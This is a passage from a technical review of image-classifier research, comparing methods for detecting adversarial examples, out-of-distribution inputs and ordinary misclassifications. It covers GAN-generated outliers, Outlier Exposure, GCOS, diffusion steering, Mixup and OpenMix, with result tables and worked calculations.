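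The theorem does not rule out such detectors. The search in step 2 could take far too long to run, so a good detector need not yield a practical classifier. Tramèr is still suspicious because robust classifiers seem to be limited by the amount of training data, not computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. The factor of two also leaves room for detection to be somewhat easier. Among methods with mathematically proven robustness, the best classifier had 39% robust accuracy for pixel changes up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255, which is about what the theorem would suggest.

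The proof also needs a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto part of an image. It doesn't limit how well a classifier can flag ordinary mistakes either, because it concerns the worst image an attacker can find near a given one, and ordinary mistakes come from images that weren't chosen to fool the classifier.

### Why the attacker must know the detector

Many of the 14 detectors looked better than they were because the researchers had tested them on a fixed set of attacks, which shows only that a detector recognises those attacks. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows how the detector works includes it in the optimisation and searches for a change that both makes the classifier wrong and keeps the detector's score high. The detector, like the classifier, is a function of the image, so there is no general reason for it to be harder to fool.

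Even adaptive tests can be too weak. In the SVHN test above, the best single attack succeeded on only 23.6% of the images against CCAT, but all the attacks together succeeded on 39.1%. Against standard adversarial training, the best single attack was already at 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%. A researcher with one attack would have greatly overestimated CCAT's advantage. Chen and colleagues later designed stronger attacks and measured a loss of 0.547 for CCAT on SVHN, even with free rejection of altered images. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the loss also counts unaltered images that the network rejects or gets wrong.)

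Ordinary mistakes don't adapt to the detector, so a fixed set of natural images is a fair test of misclassification detection. A score that an attacker could easily defeat may still be useful for detecting these mistakes.

### Does any of this help with ordinary mistakes?

The usual tests of adversarial detection can't show whether a detector exposes ordinary mistakes, because catching one doesn't improve the score. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every rejection of an unaltered image as an error, even when the classifier would have been wrong. The total robust loss likewise penalizes rejecting an unaltered image as much as misclassifying it. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train one detector per class to separate natural images of that class from attacked images of other classes. Their measure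 of detection counts accepting any natural image as a success, even if the classifier gets it wrong.

Adversarial and ordinary mistakes may also look different to a detector. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compared a network's class probabilities for an image and its mirror image, and treated a large difference as a sign of a mistake. On ImageNet, this score detected attacks almost perfectly when the attacker didn't know about it, but it separated ordinary mistakes from correct predictions less well. For ordinary mistakes, the paper added a small network that learned from real errors, preferably on held-out images. It did not use adversarial training, so it shows only that a score can be excellent for detecting attacks and mediocre for detecting ordinary mistakes.

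Pang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they also tested each method on unaltered images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and set the threshold on the maximum softmax score to accept 95% of correct predictions.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all unaltered images | 95.4% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy among accepted predictions | 98.4% | 87.4% |
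| Mistakes per 10,000 images | 464 | 1,733 |
| Mistakes accepted (calculated) | about 147 | about 1,130 |
| FPR95 (calculated) | about 32% | about 65% |

Adversarial training with correct labels made ordinary mistakes nearly four times as common, and the threshold missed a larger share of them. Much of the harm may come from the loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues reported that a WideResNet with ordinary training had similar accuracy (80.8%) on the harder CIFAR-100, and also a high FPR95 (56.6%).

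The methods designed for rejection reduced this harm but did not remove it. These are the results on unaltered images, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions:

| Training | Confidence score | Accuracy among accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Maximum softmax | 86.5% | 0.857 |
| Adversarial training | R-Con | 86.9% | 0.861 |
| TRADES | Maximum softmax | 86.1% | 0.837 |
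| TRADES | R-Con | 86.5% | 0.849 |
| CCAT | Maximum softmax | 92.4% | 0.806 |
| CCAT | R-Con | 94.1% | 0.909 |

R-Con did better than the maximum softmax score in all three pairs, by about ten AUROC points with CCAT and by about one point or less with the other two. But the best combination reached 94.1%, well below the 98.4% that the network with ordinary training reached with a plain softmax threshold. For someone who expects no attacks, ordinary training was the better choice in this experiment.

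Tuning for attacks can let more ordinary mistakes through. The rejection loss contains a temperature that controls how extreme its class probabilities are. When the temperature was lowered from 1/2 to 1/8, accuracy among accepted predictions rose from 59.1% to 61.1% on attacked images but fell from 86.9% to 85.2% on unaltered ones.

Results from Stutz and colleagues look more favourable to teaching classifiers to be unsure. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, CCAT had a higher error rate than ordinary training when both networks answered everything (10.1% compared with 8.3%). Its error rate was lower (6.7% compared with 7.4%) after each network had rejected its least confident predictions while still accepting 99% of its correct ones. These figures imply that CCAT rejected about 37% of its mistakes and the ordinary network about 13%.

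However, CCAT also answered fewer images, about 95.4% compared with 98.0%. The ordinary network would have to withhold another 2.6% of the images to match CCAT's error rate at the same coverage, and about a third of those would have to be mistakes. That seems achievable, since more than half of the predictions it had already withheld were mistakes. The ordinary network was also a fairly weak baseline, with an error rate of 8.3%, against 4.6% for the ordinary ResNet-18 in Pang and colleagues' study. On SVHN, both networks rejected about 29% of their mistakes, so CCAT's apparent advantage disappears.

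CCAT did better on CIFAR-10 images with natural damage such as blur and noise. Its error rate among accepted predictions was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for standard adversarial training. This suggests that training a network to be less confident on attacks can also help on images that aren't attacks. But a network can lower this error rate by rejecting more of the damaged images, so a comparison at equal coverage is needed to tell whether CCAT's confidence scores also rank the images better.

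A mixed result is plausible. CCAT trains the classifier to be less confident in the space between training images of different classes, so it should help with mistakes that fall there. But a photograph that closely resembles the training images of the wrong class, like the one with the suit, falls where CCAT trains the classifier to be highly confident.

Both studies used small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images, and neither was designed to measure ordinary mistakes, so they provide limited evidence about larger and more recent classifiers. They also don't establish whether the attacks contribute to R-Con's gains on unaltered images. Training R-Con on the ordinary ResNet-18 twice, once with only unaltered images and once with attacked images used only for the correction, would help show whether they do. Freezing the classifier's parameters, as was done for ConfidNet and ObsNet, would keep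 its accuracy the same in both versions.

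## Can generative models supply the unfamiliar inputs a classifier should doubt?

An adversarial example is a slightly altered real image of a known class. A classifier in use also receives images that belong to no known class, such as the photograph of a meerkat given to the ape–bear classifier. Training it to flag such inputs requires examples of them, and nobody can collect examples of everything that is neither an ape nor a bear. A generative model might be able to produce the most important ones.

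### A generator that looks for the edge of the data

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that an image is real. As the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, the generator has to produce more realistic images, so a successful GAN produces images that resemble its training set.

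Imitations of apes and bears are not much use here, because the classifier should be confident about them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, therefore changed the generator's objective and trained the GAN together with the classifier. The classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\big], \qquad \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k}.$$

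The cross-entropy on real images is the usual classification loss. The KL divergence measures how far the class probabilities for a generated image are from $U$, an even spread over all $K$ classes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The divergence grows with the classifier's confidence. For the ape–bear classifier, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a divergence of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61.

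The generator minimises

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big].$$

A typical picture of an ape would pass the discriminator as real, but the classifier labels it with high confidence, so the divergence is high. Random noise may get a low-confidence prediction, but the discriminator easily identifies it as fake. The generator does best with images that look fairly real and still get low-confidence predictions. These should lie near the edge of the training data or between two classes. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn.

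Lee and colleagues used a toy example to show why the edge matters. They drew two classes of points from two Gaussian distributions in a plane and trained a small network with the classifier loss above, using 100 randomly placed outliers instead of a generator. When the outliers came from a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis, the network remained overconfident in regions next to the two classes. When they came from a square running from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the classes and unsure everywhere else in the large square. The small square has about a sixth of the area, so the same 100 points cover the surroundings of the data much more densely. The space of images with thousands of pixels is far too large to cover with scattered points.

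The image experiments used a 13-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 or on the house numbers of SVHN. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught by the maximum softmax score when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class images (100% minus FPR95). TinyImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes. The column for collected outliers is for a network trained without a GAN to be unsure about the other dataset of the pair.

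| Known classes | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Collected outliers | Joint training with GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (used in training) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (used in training) | 90.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

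The CIFAR-10 network that trained on house numbers as examples of unfamiliar inputs learned to flag house numbers but little else unfamiliar. Training with GAN samples improved detection on all three outlier sets, although the network still failed to flag more than 60% of the outliers. Its classification accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The method was meant to detect outliers without using examples of them, but Lee and colleagues chose $\beta$ and other settings using 1,000 images from each outlier set and reported the best test result.

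### How much of the edge do the samples cover?

A generator can satisfy its objective by producing only one kind of edge image, because the loss doesn't reward variety. Lee and colleagues tried adding a penalty for generated images that resemble one another. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the penalty raised the share of LSUN scenes flagged as unfamiliar from 39.1% to 49.1%, but lowered the share of house numbers flagged from 25.4% to 13.2%. They left the penalty as an option.

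Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined how well generated points cover the boundary of the training data. Lee and colleagues had published a plot of generated points surrounding two Gaussian classes, but the classifier they used had already been trained on outliers near the data, which the generator was supposed to supply. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the classifier and generator together from the start, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. They expect the problem to be worse for images, which seems likely, though a two-dimensional plot can't establish it.

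Their other objection, which would apply even if the samples covered the whole boundary, is to Lee and colleagues' assumption that low confidence at the edge spreads outwards. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so each raw score eventually changes at a constant rate as the input moves away from the data in a fixed direction. Confidence therefore approaches 1 unless two classes tie for the highest rate. For example, if the raw scores for "ape" and "bear" grow as $0.3t$ and $0.2t$, where $t$ is the distance, they differ by $0.1t$, so the probability of "ape" is 0.73 at a distance of 10 and 0.993 at 50.

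Pixel values can't grow without limit, so this result doesn't carry over directly to images. But in a two-dimensional test, a network trained to be unsure about outliers near the data was highly confident about many points further out in the same square from −50 to 50. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' toy example. The placement of the training outliers may explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues drew theirs from a whole square, not just from near the classes.

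A network with a reject class did well in the same test. If the reject score rises fastest in every direction away from the data, growing confidence far from the data is harmless, because the network is then confident in rejecting. Vernekar and colleagues therefore recommend a reject class for boundary samples, though they can't guarantee that training will find this solution. When the training outliers came from the entire square, both approaches worked.

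The image results of Lee and colleagues favor the low-confidence target over a reject class. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the training outliers, a reject class caught none of the LSUN scenes, while the low-confidence target caught 10.5%. This suggests that a reject class is the riskier choice when the training outliers surround little of the known data. It doesn't refute the recommendation, because house numbers surround only a small part of the CIFAR-10 data, if any.

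*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, by Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), replaces the GAN with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (eight, for the handwritten digits of MNIST) and reconstructs it from them. The images it can reconstruct form a curved surface within the space of all possible images, and the method generates outliers in two ways:

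- It moves a training image off the surface. The new image is $x + \beta v$, where $v$ is a random direction perpendicular to the surface and $\beta$ is here a step size between 0.1 and 1. Most of these changes affect the background.
- It stays on the surface but moves to the edge of a class, by decoding numbers that lie just as far from the class average as the radius that encloses 95% of the training images. These changes affect the digit itself.

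Every training image can serve as a starting point, so the outliers can't all end up in one place. A classifier with a reject class trained on these outliers accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters as digits at the 95% threshold, compared with 31.0% for joint GAN training. For printed letters in various fonts, the figures were 0.0% and 26.5%. Accuracy on digits was 98.9% instead of 99.0%. The two methods differ in both their samples and their training target, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better coverage. Digits are also much easier to model than photographs.

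### Collected outliers beat the GAN

House numbers were a poor choice of outlier for CIFAR-10, but a larger and more varied collection might cover the surroundings better than any generator. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and continued its training with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\right],$$

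with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images. The outlier term equals the KL divergence of Lee and colleagues plus the constant $\log K$, so the two methods push the classifier in exactly the same direction. They differ in where the outliers come from. For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing the ones that also appear in CIFAR.

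The outlier sets used to test each classifier were not part of this collection. The AUROC of the maximum softmax score rose from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100.

They also ran the public code of Lee and colleagues, this time with its default settings and one network for all the outlier sets, so that the method was not tuned to the test outliers. Then they continued training the same network with collected outliers. FPR95 here is the share of known-class images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers, the reverse of its usual meaning.

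| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.881 | 32.3% | 0.672 | 66.6% |
| Joint with GAN | 0.896 | 37.3% | 0.693 | 66.2% |
| Joint with GAN, then collected outliers | 0.972 | 11.8% | 0.779 | 49.0% |

Without tuning on the test outliers, the GAN added about two points of AUROC and made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10. The collected outliers added a further 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100.

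Variety seems to matter more than whether the outliers are real. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from some of the CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5 (out of 100) with 10 classes, 85.1 with 30 and 85.3 with 50. The number of images matters less, as 50,000 of the 80 million images worked almost as well as all of them. Outliers made by adding noise to training images did not help, because the classifier learned to recognise the noise.

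This is a serious problem for the GAN approach, but not for generated outliers in general. A hospital that classifies brain scans has no collection of 80 million strange scans, and holiday photographs may be too easy to tell from scans to teach the classifier much. In experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers too unlike the training data produced weaker detectors.

### Outliers without pictures

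A classifier's last layer receives only a list of numbers, the features that the earlier layers compute from the image. An outlier for the last layer can therefore be a list of numbers that doesn't come from any image. A GAN can generate such lists directly, which avoids the hardest part of its task, producing convincing images.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), by Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), builds on an earlier method of this kind, VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis). VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples outliers from its unlikely outer regions. Karzanov and Detyniecki object that the features of real classes aren't distributed so regularly. In GCOS, they instead choose a direction and a distance for each outlier.

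For each class, the method finds the directions in which the features vary most, keeps as many as are needed to account for about 90% of the variance, and uses the remaining ones. A small step along a direction in which the class hardly varies already leads to an unusual combination of features. The outlier is

$$z = \mu \pm \alpha v,$$

where $\mu$ is the class average, $v$ is a low-variance direction and $\alpha$ is the distance.

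To set $\alpha$, GCOS measures how far held-out images of the class lie from the class average, using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. The outlier's distance must fall between the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances. If those percentiles are 9 and 16, then in a direction with a variance of 0.04, the outlier's distance is $\alpha^2/0.04$, so $\alpha$ must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. This range makes the outliers strange enough to reject but not so strange that the classifier can learn nothing from them. An extra loss term penalises the classifier unless the outliers' strangeness scores exceed those of real features by a margin.

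Karzanov and Detyniecki tested outliers that resemble the training data. In Colored MNIST, each digit has a fixed colour in training, and the outliers are digits in the wrong colour. The other outliers are dogs of similar but unseen breeds, defective examples of known industrial products, and eye scans showing diseases other than the one in training. NCIS is a competing method that generates images. The table gives AUROC.

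| Outliers | No outlier training | VOS | NCIS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the wrong colour | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.995 |
| Unseen dog breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Defective products | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Other eye diseases | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.792 |

GCOS was best on three of the four tests, but its lead over NCIS on dogs is tiny, and that test has only 100 images of known breeds. On eye scans, the most realistic test, 73% of the other diseases still passed at the 95% threshold. VOS made the classifier much worse at detecting defective products, so outliers in feature space can also do harm.

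The paper also lists results for simpler scores, but these results are hard to interpret. Its column without outlier training uses the energy score, which combines all the raw scores and is usually close to the largest one. Yet on dogs, the largest raw score has an AUROC of only 0.584, compared with 0.884 for energy. This gap suggests that the two results come from different classifiers or test set-ups, so the comparison with simple scores is less reliable than the one in the table.

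GCOS takes little compute compared with methods that generate images. It analyses recent features during training and runs a short search for $\alpha$ in each direction. It also needs labelled images set aside for calibration, which is a real drawback when there are only 1,394 training images, as with the dogs.

### Diffusion models steered by the classifier

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. These models produce far better images than the GANs of 2017. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier itself to steer Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, away from the known classes.

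The process starts with a text prompt for a known class, such as "a high-quality image of the hen", which keeps the result near the training data. At each step, the method estimates what the finished image will look like, passes this estimate to the classifier and shifts the image in the direction that makes it more unusual. It measures unusualness in one of two ways. The energy,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k(x)),$$

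is high when none of the raw class scores is large. With raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 it is −2.49, and with four zeros it is −1.39. The alternative is the distance from the image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. Energy tends to produce abstract or surreal hens, while the feature distance tends to produce realistic hens with odd plumage or poses.

Gao and colleagues addressed coverage by varying how strongly they steered generation. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they generated five images at each of 25 energy settings and 15 images at each of seven feature-distance settings, 23,000 in all. They then continued training a ResNet-34 to separate these images from real ones by their energy. The test outliers were photographs of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. FPR95 is again the share of outliers accepted.

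| Training and score | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy | 48.7% | 0.895 | 87.6% |
| Energy-steered images, energy | 32.2% | 0.923 | 87.0% |
| Feature-steered images, energy | 32.9% | 0.920 | 87.2% |
| Both kinds of image, energy | 30.8% | 0.928 | 87.2% |
| Both kinds of image, combined score | 17.7% | 0.963 | 87.2% |

The generated images account for 18 of the 31 points by which FPR95 fell. The other 13 come from a score that combines energy with feature distance. The method sets the mix by comparing the feature distances of the whole test set with those of known-class images, but a system that receives one photograph at a time has no such test set. The best mix also depends on which outliers the system encounters. Even for the ordinary classifier, choosing the better of the two scores for each outlier set would lower the average FPR95 from 48.7% to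 35.0%. With the energy score alone, GOOD's lead over NCIS, which had an FPR95 of 33.9%, shrinks from 16 points to three.

Using both kinds of steering was only about 1.4 points better than using energy alone, so this form of extra variety added little. The steering makes each image take 5.7 times as long to generate, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need only a fifth as many images as earlier diffusion methods, so the total generation time would be about the same.

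The main comparisons in GOOD and GCOS don't include a classifier trained on a large set of collected outliers, so they don't overturn the result of Hendrycks and colleagues. GOOD may also work better than a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 partly because its generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself trained on a much larger and more varied set of collected images.

### What these tests measure

All of these experiments test how well a score separates known classes from unknown ones, so a misclassified image of a known class counts as one to accept. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, trained jointly with a GAN, was 81.4% accurate, so it misclassified about 1,860 of the 10,000 test images. A threshold that accepts 95% of the test images rejects only 500. At least 1,360 of the misclassified images, or 73%, would be accepted even if the classifier caught every outlier.

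A classifier can label some outliers correctly, such as a 3 in the wrong colour as "3" or a broken bottle as "bottle". In the tests on Colored MNIST and defective products, a score still does better if it flags these inputs.

Lee and colleagues checked the classifier's probabilities on known classes. Joint training reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 14.6%, but that doesn't show that mistakes became easier to flag.

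The benefit may not carry over to misclassifications because of where the generated samples lie. Karzanov and Detyniecki observed that GCOS places its outliers on the far sides of neighbouring classes, not between them, and they regard this as an advantage because it leaves the boundary between the classes alone. But a dark photograph of an ape that the classifier mistakes for a bear is more likely to lie between the two classes, so images that blend known classes would be more relevant. A classifier can learn to assign low confidence to unfamiliar animals such as meerkats and remain just as confident about that photograph. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure can even make ordinary misclassifications harder to detect.

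## Why can training on outliers hide ordinary mistakes, and what repairs it?

In *OpenMix*, Zhu and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be less confident on outliers, can make the classifier's own mistakes harder to detect from its confidence. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without 300,000 assorted outlier images, none of which showed a CIFAR class.

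| Test set and network | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30.2% | 38.8% | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 38.6% | 45.9% | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 65.7% | 71.1% | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 56.6% | 63.0% | 0.885 | 0.864 |
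| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 62.8% | 70.4% | 0.862 | 0.843 |

With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 30.15% to 38.78% and accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.5%. A threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions therefore also accepts about 173 mistakes per 10,000 images, compared with about 123 after ordinary training.

AUROC for the same network hardly changed, so the damage affects only part of the ranking. More mistakes pass near the 95% threshold, but Outlier Exposure must separate some others slightly better to compensate. The harm is clearer on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell by one to two points for every network. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* lists the same figures, but it comes from the same research group, so it isn't an independent replication.

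### Where the harm comes from

Zhu and colleagues observed that Outlier Exposure lowers the average confidence of correct predictions. An uneven drop can hide mistakes by changing the order of the scores, which is all that matters for detecting them. If a correct prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.70, for example, it ranks below a mistake that stays at 0.75. A uniform drop would do no harm because it would preserve the order.

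They attribute the greater overlap between right and wrong predictions to the network's features. To measure how tightly the classes are packed, they use the ratio

$$\frac{\text{average distance between images of the same class}}{\text{average distance between class centres}}.$$

Outlier Exposure lowers this ratio, so each class becomes a tight cluster, far from the others. This makes outliers easier to detect because it leaves more empty space for them. But a dark photograph of an ape that the classifier mistakes for a bear may end up inside the tight bear cluster, where its features hardly differ from those of a real bear. In a looser cluster, it could stay near the edge and receive lower confidence.

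The evidence for this account is a correlation. An experiment that changed only the tightness of the clusters would be a stronger test. Zhu and colleagues also argue that clusters can be too loose, so the best ratio lies between too tight and too loose, and they cannot calculate it in advance.

Tight clusters can't be the whole explanation, because scores designed for outliers also do badly on a network whose features haven't changed. On the ordinary WideResNet, the energy score separates right from wrong CIFAR-10 predictions with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.931 for the maximum softmax score. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that the two tasks have different ideal rules. To catch mistakes, Chow's rule rejects an input if $\max_y p(y \mid x)$ is low. To catch outliers, the best rule rejects it if this ratio is low:

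$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{known classes})}{p(x \mid \text{outliers})}.$$

Suppose the classifier uses a single feature that averages −1 for apes and +1 for bears, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Suppose also that the classes are equally common and outliers are spread evenly.

| Feature value | Probability of the likelier class | Density of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.226 |
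| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.002 |

At 0 the classifier can only guess, so Chow's rule rejects this input first. But known images are most common there, so the ideal outlier detector accepts it most readily. At 4 the two rules disagree in the other direction.

The conflict is milder when the classes are further apart, because the space between them is then ambiguous and nearly empty, so both rules reject inputs that fall there. Zhu and colleagues say this is why the maximum softmax score is a reasonable baseline for both tasks. They argue that Outlier Exposure behaves much like training a network to separate known images from outliers, which moves the network's confidence towards the density rule and away from Chow's.

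### Mixing images of known classes

Outliers usually look quite unlike the images that a classifier gets wrong. Mixup produces training samples closer to home by blending two training images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda) x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda) y_b.$$

Here $y_a$ and $y_b$ are targets with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. An image that is 70% ape and 30% bear gets the target 0.7 for "ape" and 0.3 for "bear". The algorithm draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting Zhu and colleagues used for Mixup, most blends are close to one of the two originals.

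RegMixup keeps the unmixed images in training and adds the loss on mixed images as a second term. The network still trains on clear examples, so the mixing can be much stronger. With $\alpha = 10$, about two thirds of the mixing weights fall between 0.39 and 0.61.

Mixup is used mainly to improve accuracy and sometimes calibration, but its record at flagging mistakes is uneven. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.7% and lowered FPR95 from 43.3% to 40.7%, but AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.862. RegMixup raised accuracy to 95.1% and lowered AURC, but FPR95 rose to 50.9%, meaning that a larger share of the remaining mistakes passed the threshold.

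### OpenMix

OpenMix combines the mixing rule with outliers and a reject class. For a classifier with $K$ classes, training works as follows:

1. Add an output, number $K+1$, for "reject".
2. Draw a batch of labelled training images and an equal number of outliers, which need no labels.
3. Pair each training image with an outlier and draw $\lambda$ from Beta(10, 10).
4. Blend the two images, giving a weight of $\lambda$ to the training image and $1-\lambda$ to the outlier.
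5. Set the target to $\lambda$ for the true class and $1-\lambda$ for "reject".
6. Update the network using the usual loss on the unmixed training images plus $\gamma$ times the same loss on the mixed ones. On CIFAR, $\gamma$ is 1.

Take a photograph of an ape, an outlier showing a house, and $\lambda = 0.7$. If a pixel has a value of 0.80 in the first image and 0.30 in the second, the blend has 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65. The target is 0.7 for "ape", 0 for "bear" and 0.3 for "reject". If the network outputs 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03, the loss is

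$$-0.7 \log 0.95 - 0.3 \log 0.03 = 1.09.$$

The loss would be lowest, at 0.61, if the outputs equaled the target. The network therefore learns to assign a lower probability to "ape" when other material obscures the ape, without raising the probability of "bear".

At test time, the classifier can no longer predict "reject", so it predicts the most probable of the original classes and uses that class's probability as its confidence. The paper doesn't specify whether the softmax still includes the "reject" output. With outputs of 0.60 for "ape", 0.10 for "bear" and 0.30 for "reject", the confidence is 0.60 if the softmax includes "reject" and 0.86 if it doesn't.

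These are the results for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9% | 0.931 | 30.2% | 4.76 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 0.931 | 38.8% | 4.83 |
| Mixup | 96.7% | 0.908 | 29.7% | 5.30 |
| RegMixup | 97.1% | 0.923 | 37.5% | 3.36 |
| OpenMix | 97.2% | 0.948 | 22.1% | 2.32 |

OpenMix lowered FPR95 to 22.08%. Together with the higher accuracy, this reduced the mistakes that pass the threshold from about 123 to about 63 per 10,000 images.

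This was the largest improvement among the six combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 improved by 3.7 and 5.1 points for the other two networks. On CIFAR-100, it improved by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, about as much as the results vary between training runs. AUROC improved in all six cases, by 0.4 to 2.0 points.

Higher accuracy accounts for about 61% to 73% of OpenMix's improvement in AUGRC over ordinary training, depending on whether the change in accuracy or the change in AUROC is applied first. AUGRC, calculated from the accuracy and AUROC in the table, falls from 0.0035 with ordinary training to 0.0018 with OpenMix. Raising accuracy to OpenMix's level without changing AUROC would lower it to 0.0023.

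Zhu and colleagues also compared OpenMix with ConfidNet on VGG-16, an older network that makes enough training errors for ConfidNet to learn from, but this comparison is best left aside. They reported a lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10 for OpenMix (38.5%) than for ConfidNet (45.1%). However, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports exactly the same VGG-16 results, including the variation between runs, for a different method, so at least one of the two sets must be a copying error.

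### Which part does the work?

Zhu and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | AURC × 1,000 | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.52 | 0.901 | 43.3% | 94.3% |
| Reject class, unmixed outliers | 9.55 | 0.912 | 40.0% | 94.0% |
| Mixed outliers, no reject class | 12.38 | 0.871 | 61.8% | 93.8% |
| OpenMix (both) | 6.31 | 0.921 | 39.6% | 95.0% |

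Mixing alone did far more damage than plain Outlier Exposure, which had an FPR95 of 46.9% on this network. Without a reject class, the outlier's share of the target has to go to the known classes. The 70% ape image gets 0.85 for "ape" and 0.15 for "bear", although it contains no bear. Since the blends are close to real photographs of apes, the network may well become less confident about those too.

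Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, had proposed this same target for detecting outliers. They worked with classifiers for narrow subjects such as birds or aircraft, where the outliers are unseen bird species or aircraft models. On three of their four datasets, every existing method they tried caught fewer than 30% of these outliers. Even a large and varied collection of training outliers hardly helped, because it didn't cover the space close to the known classes. Blending outliers with known images fills that space and improved detection. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends this approach by mixing the raw class scores of the two images. Zhang and colleagues' target helped detect unseen species, but it made ordinary mistakes harder to flag when Zhu and colleagues tried it.

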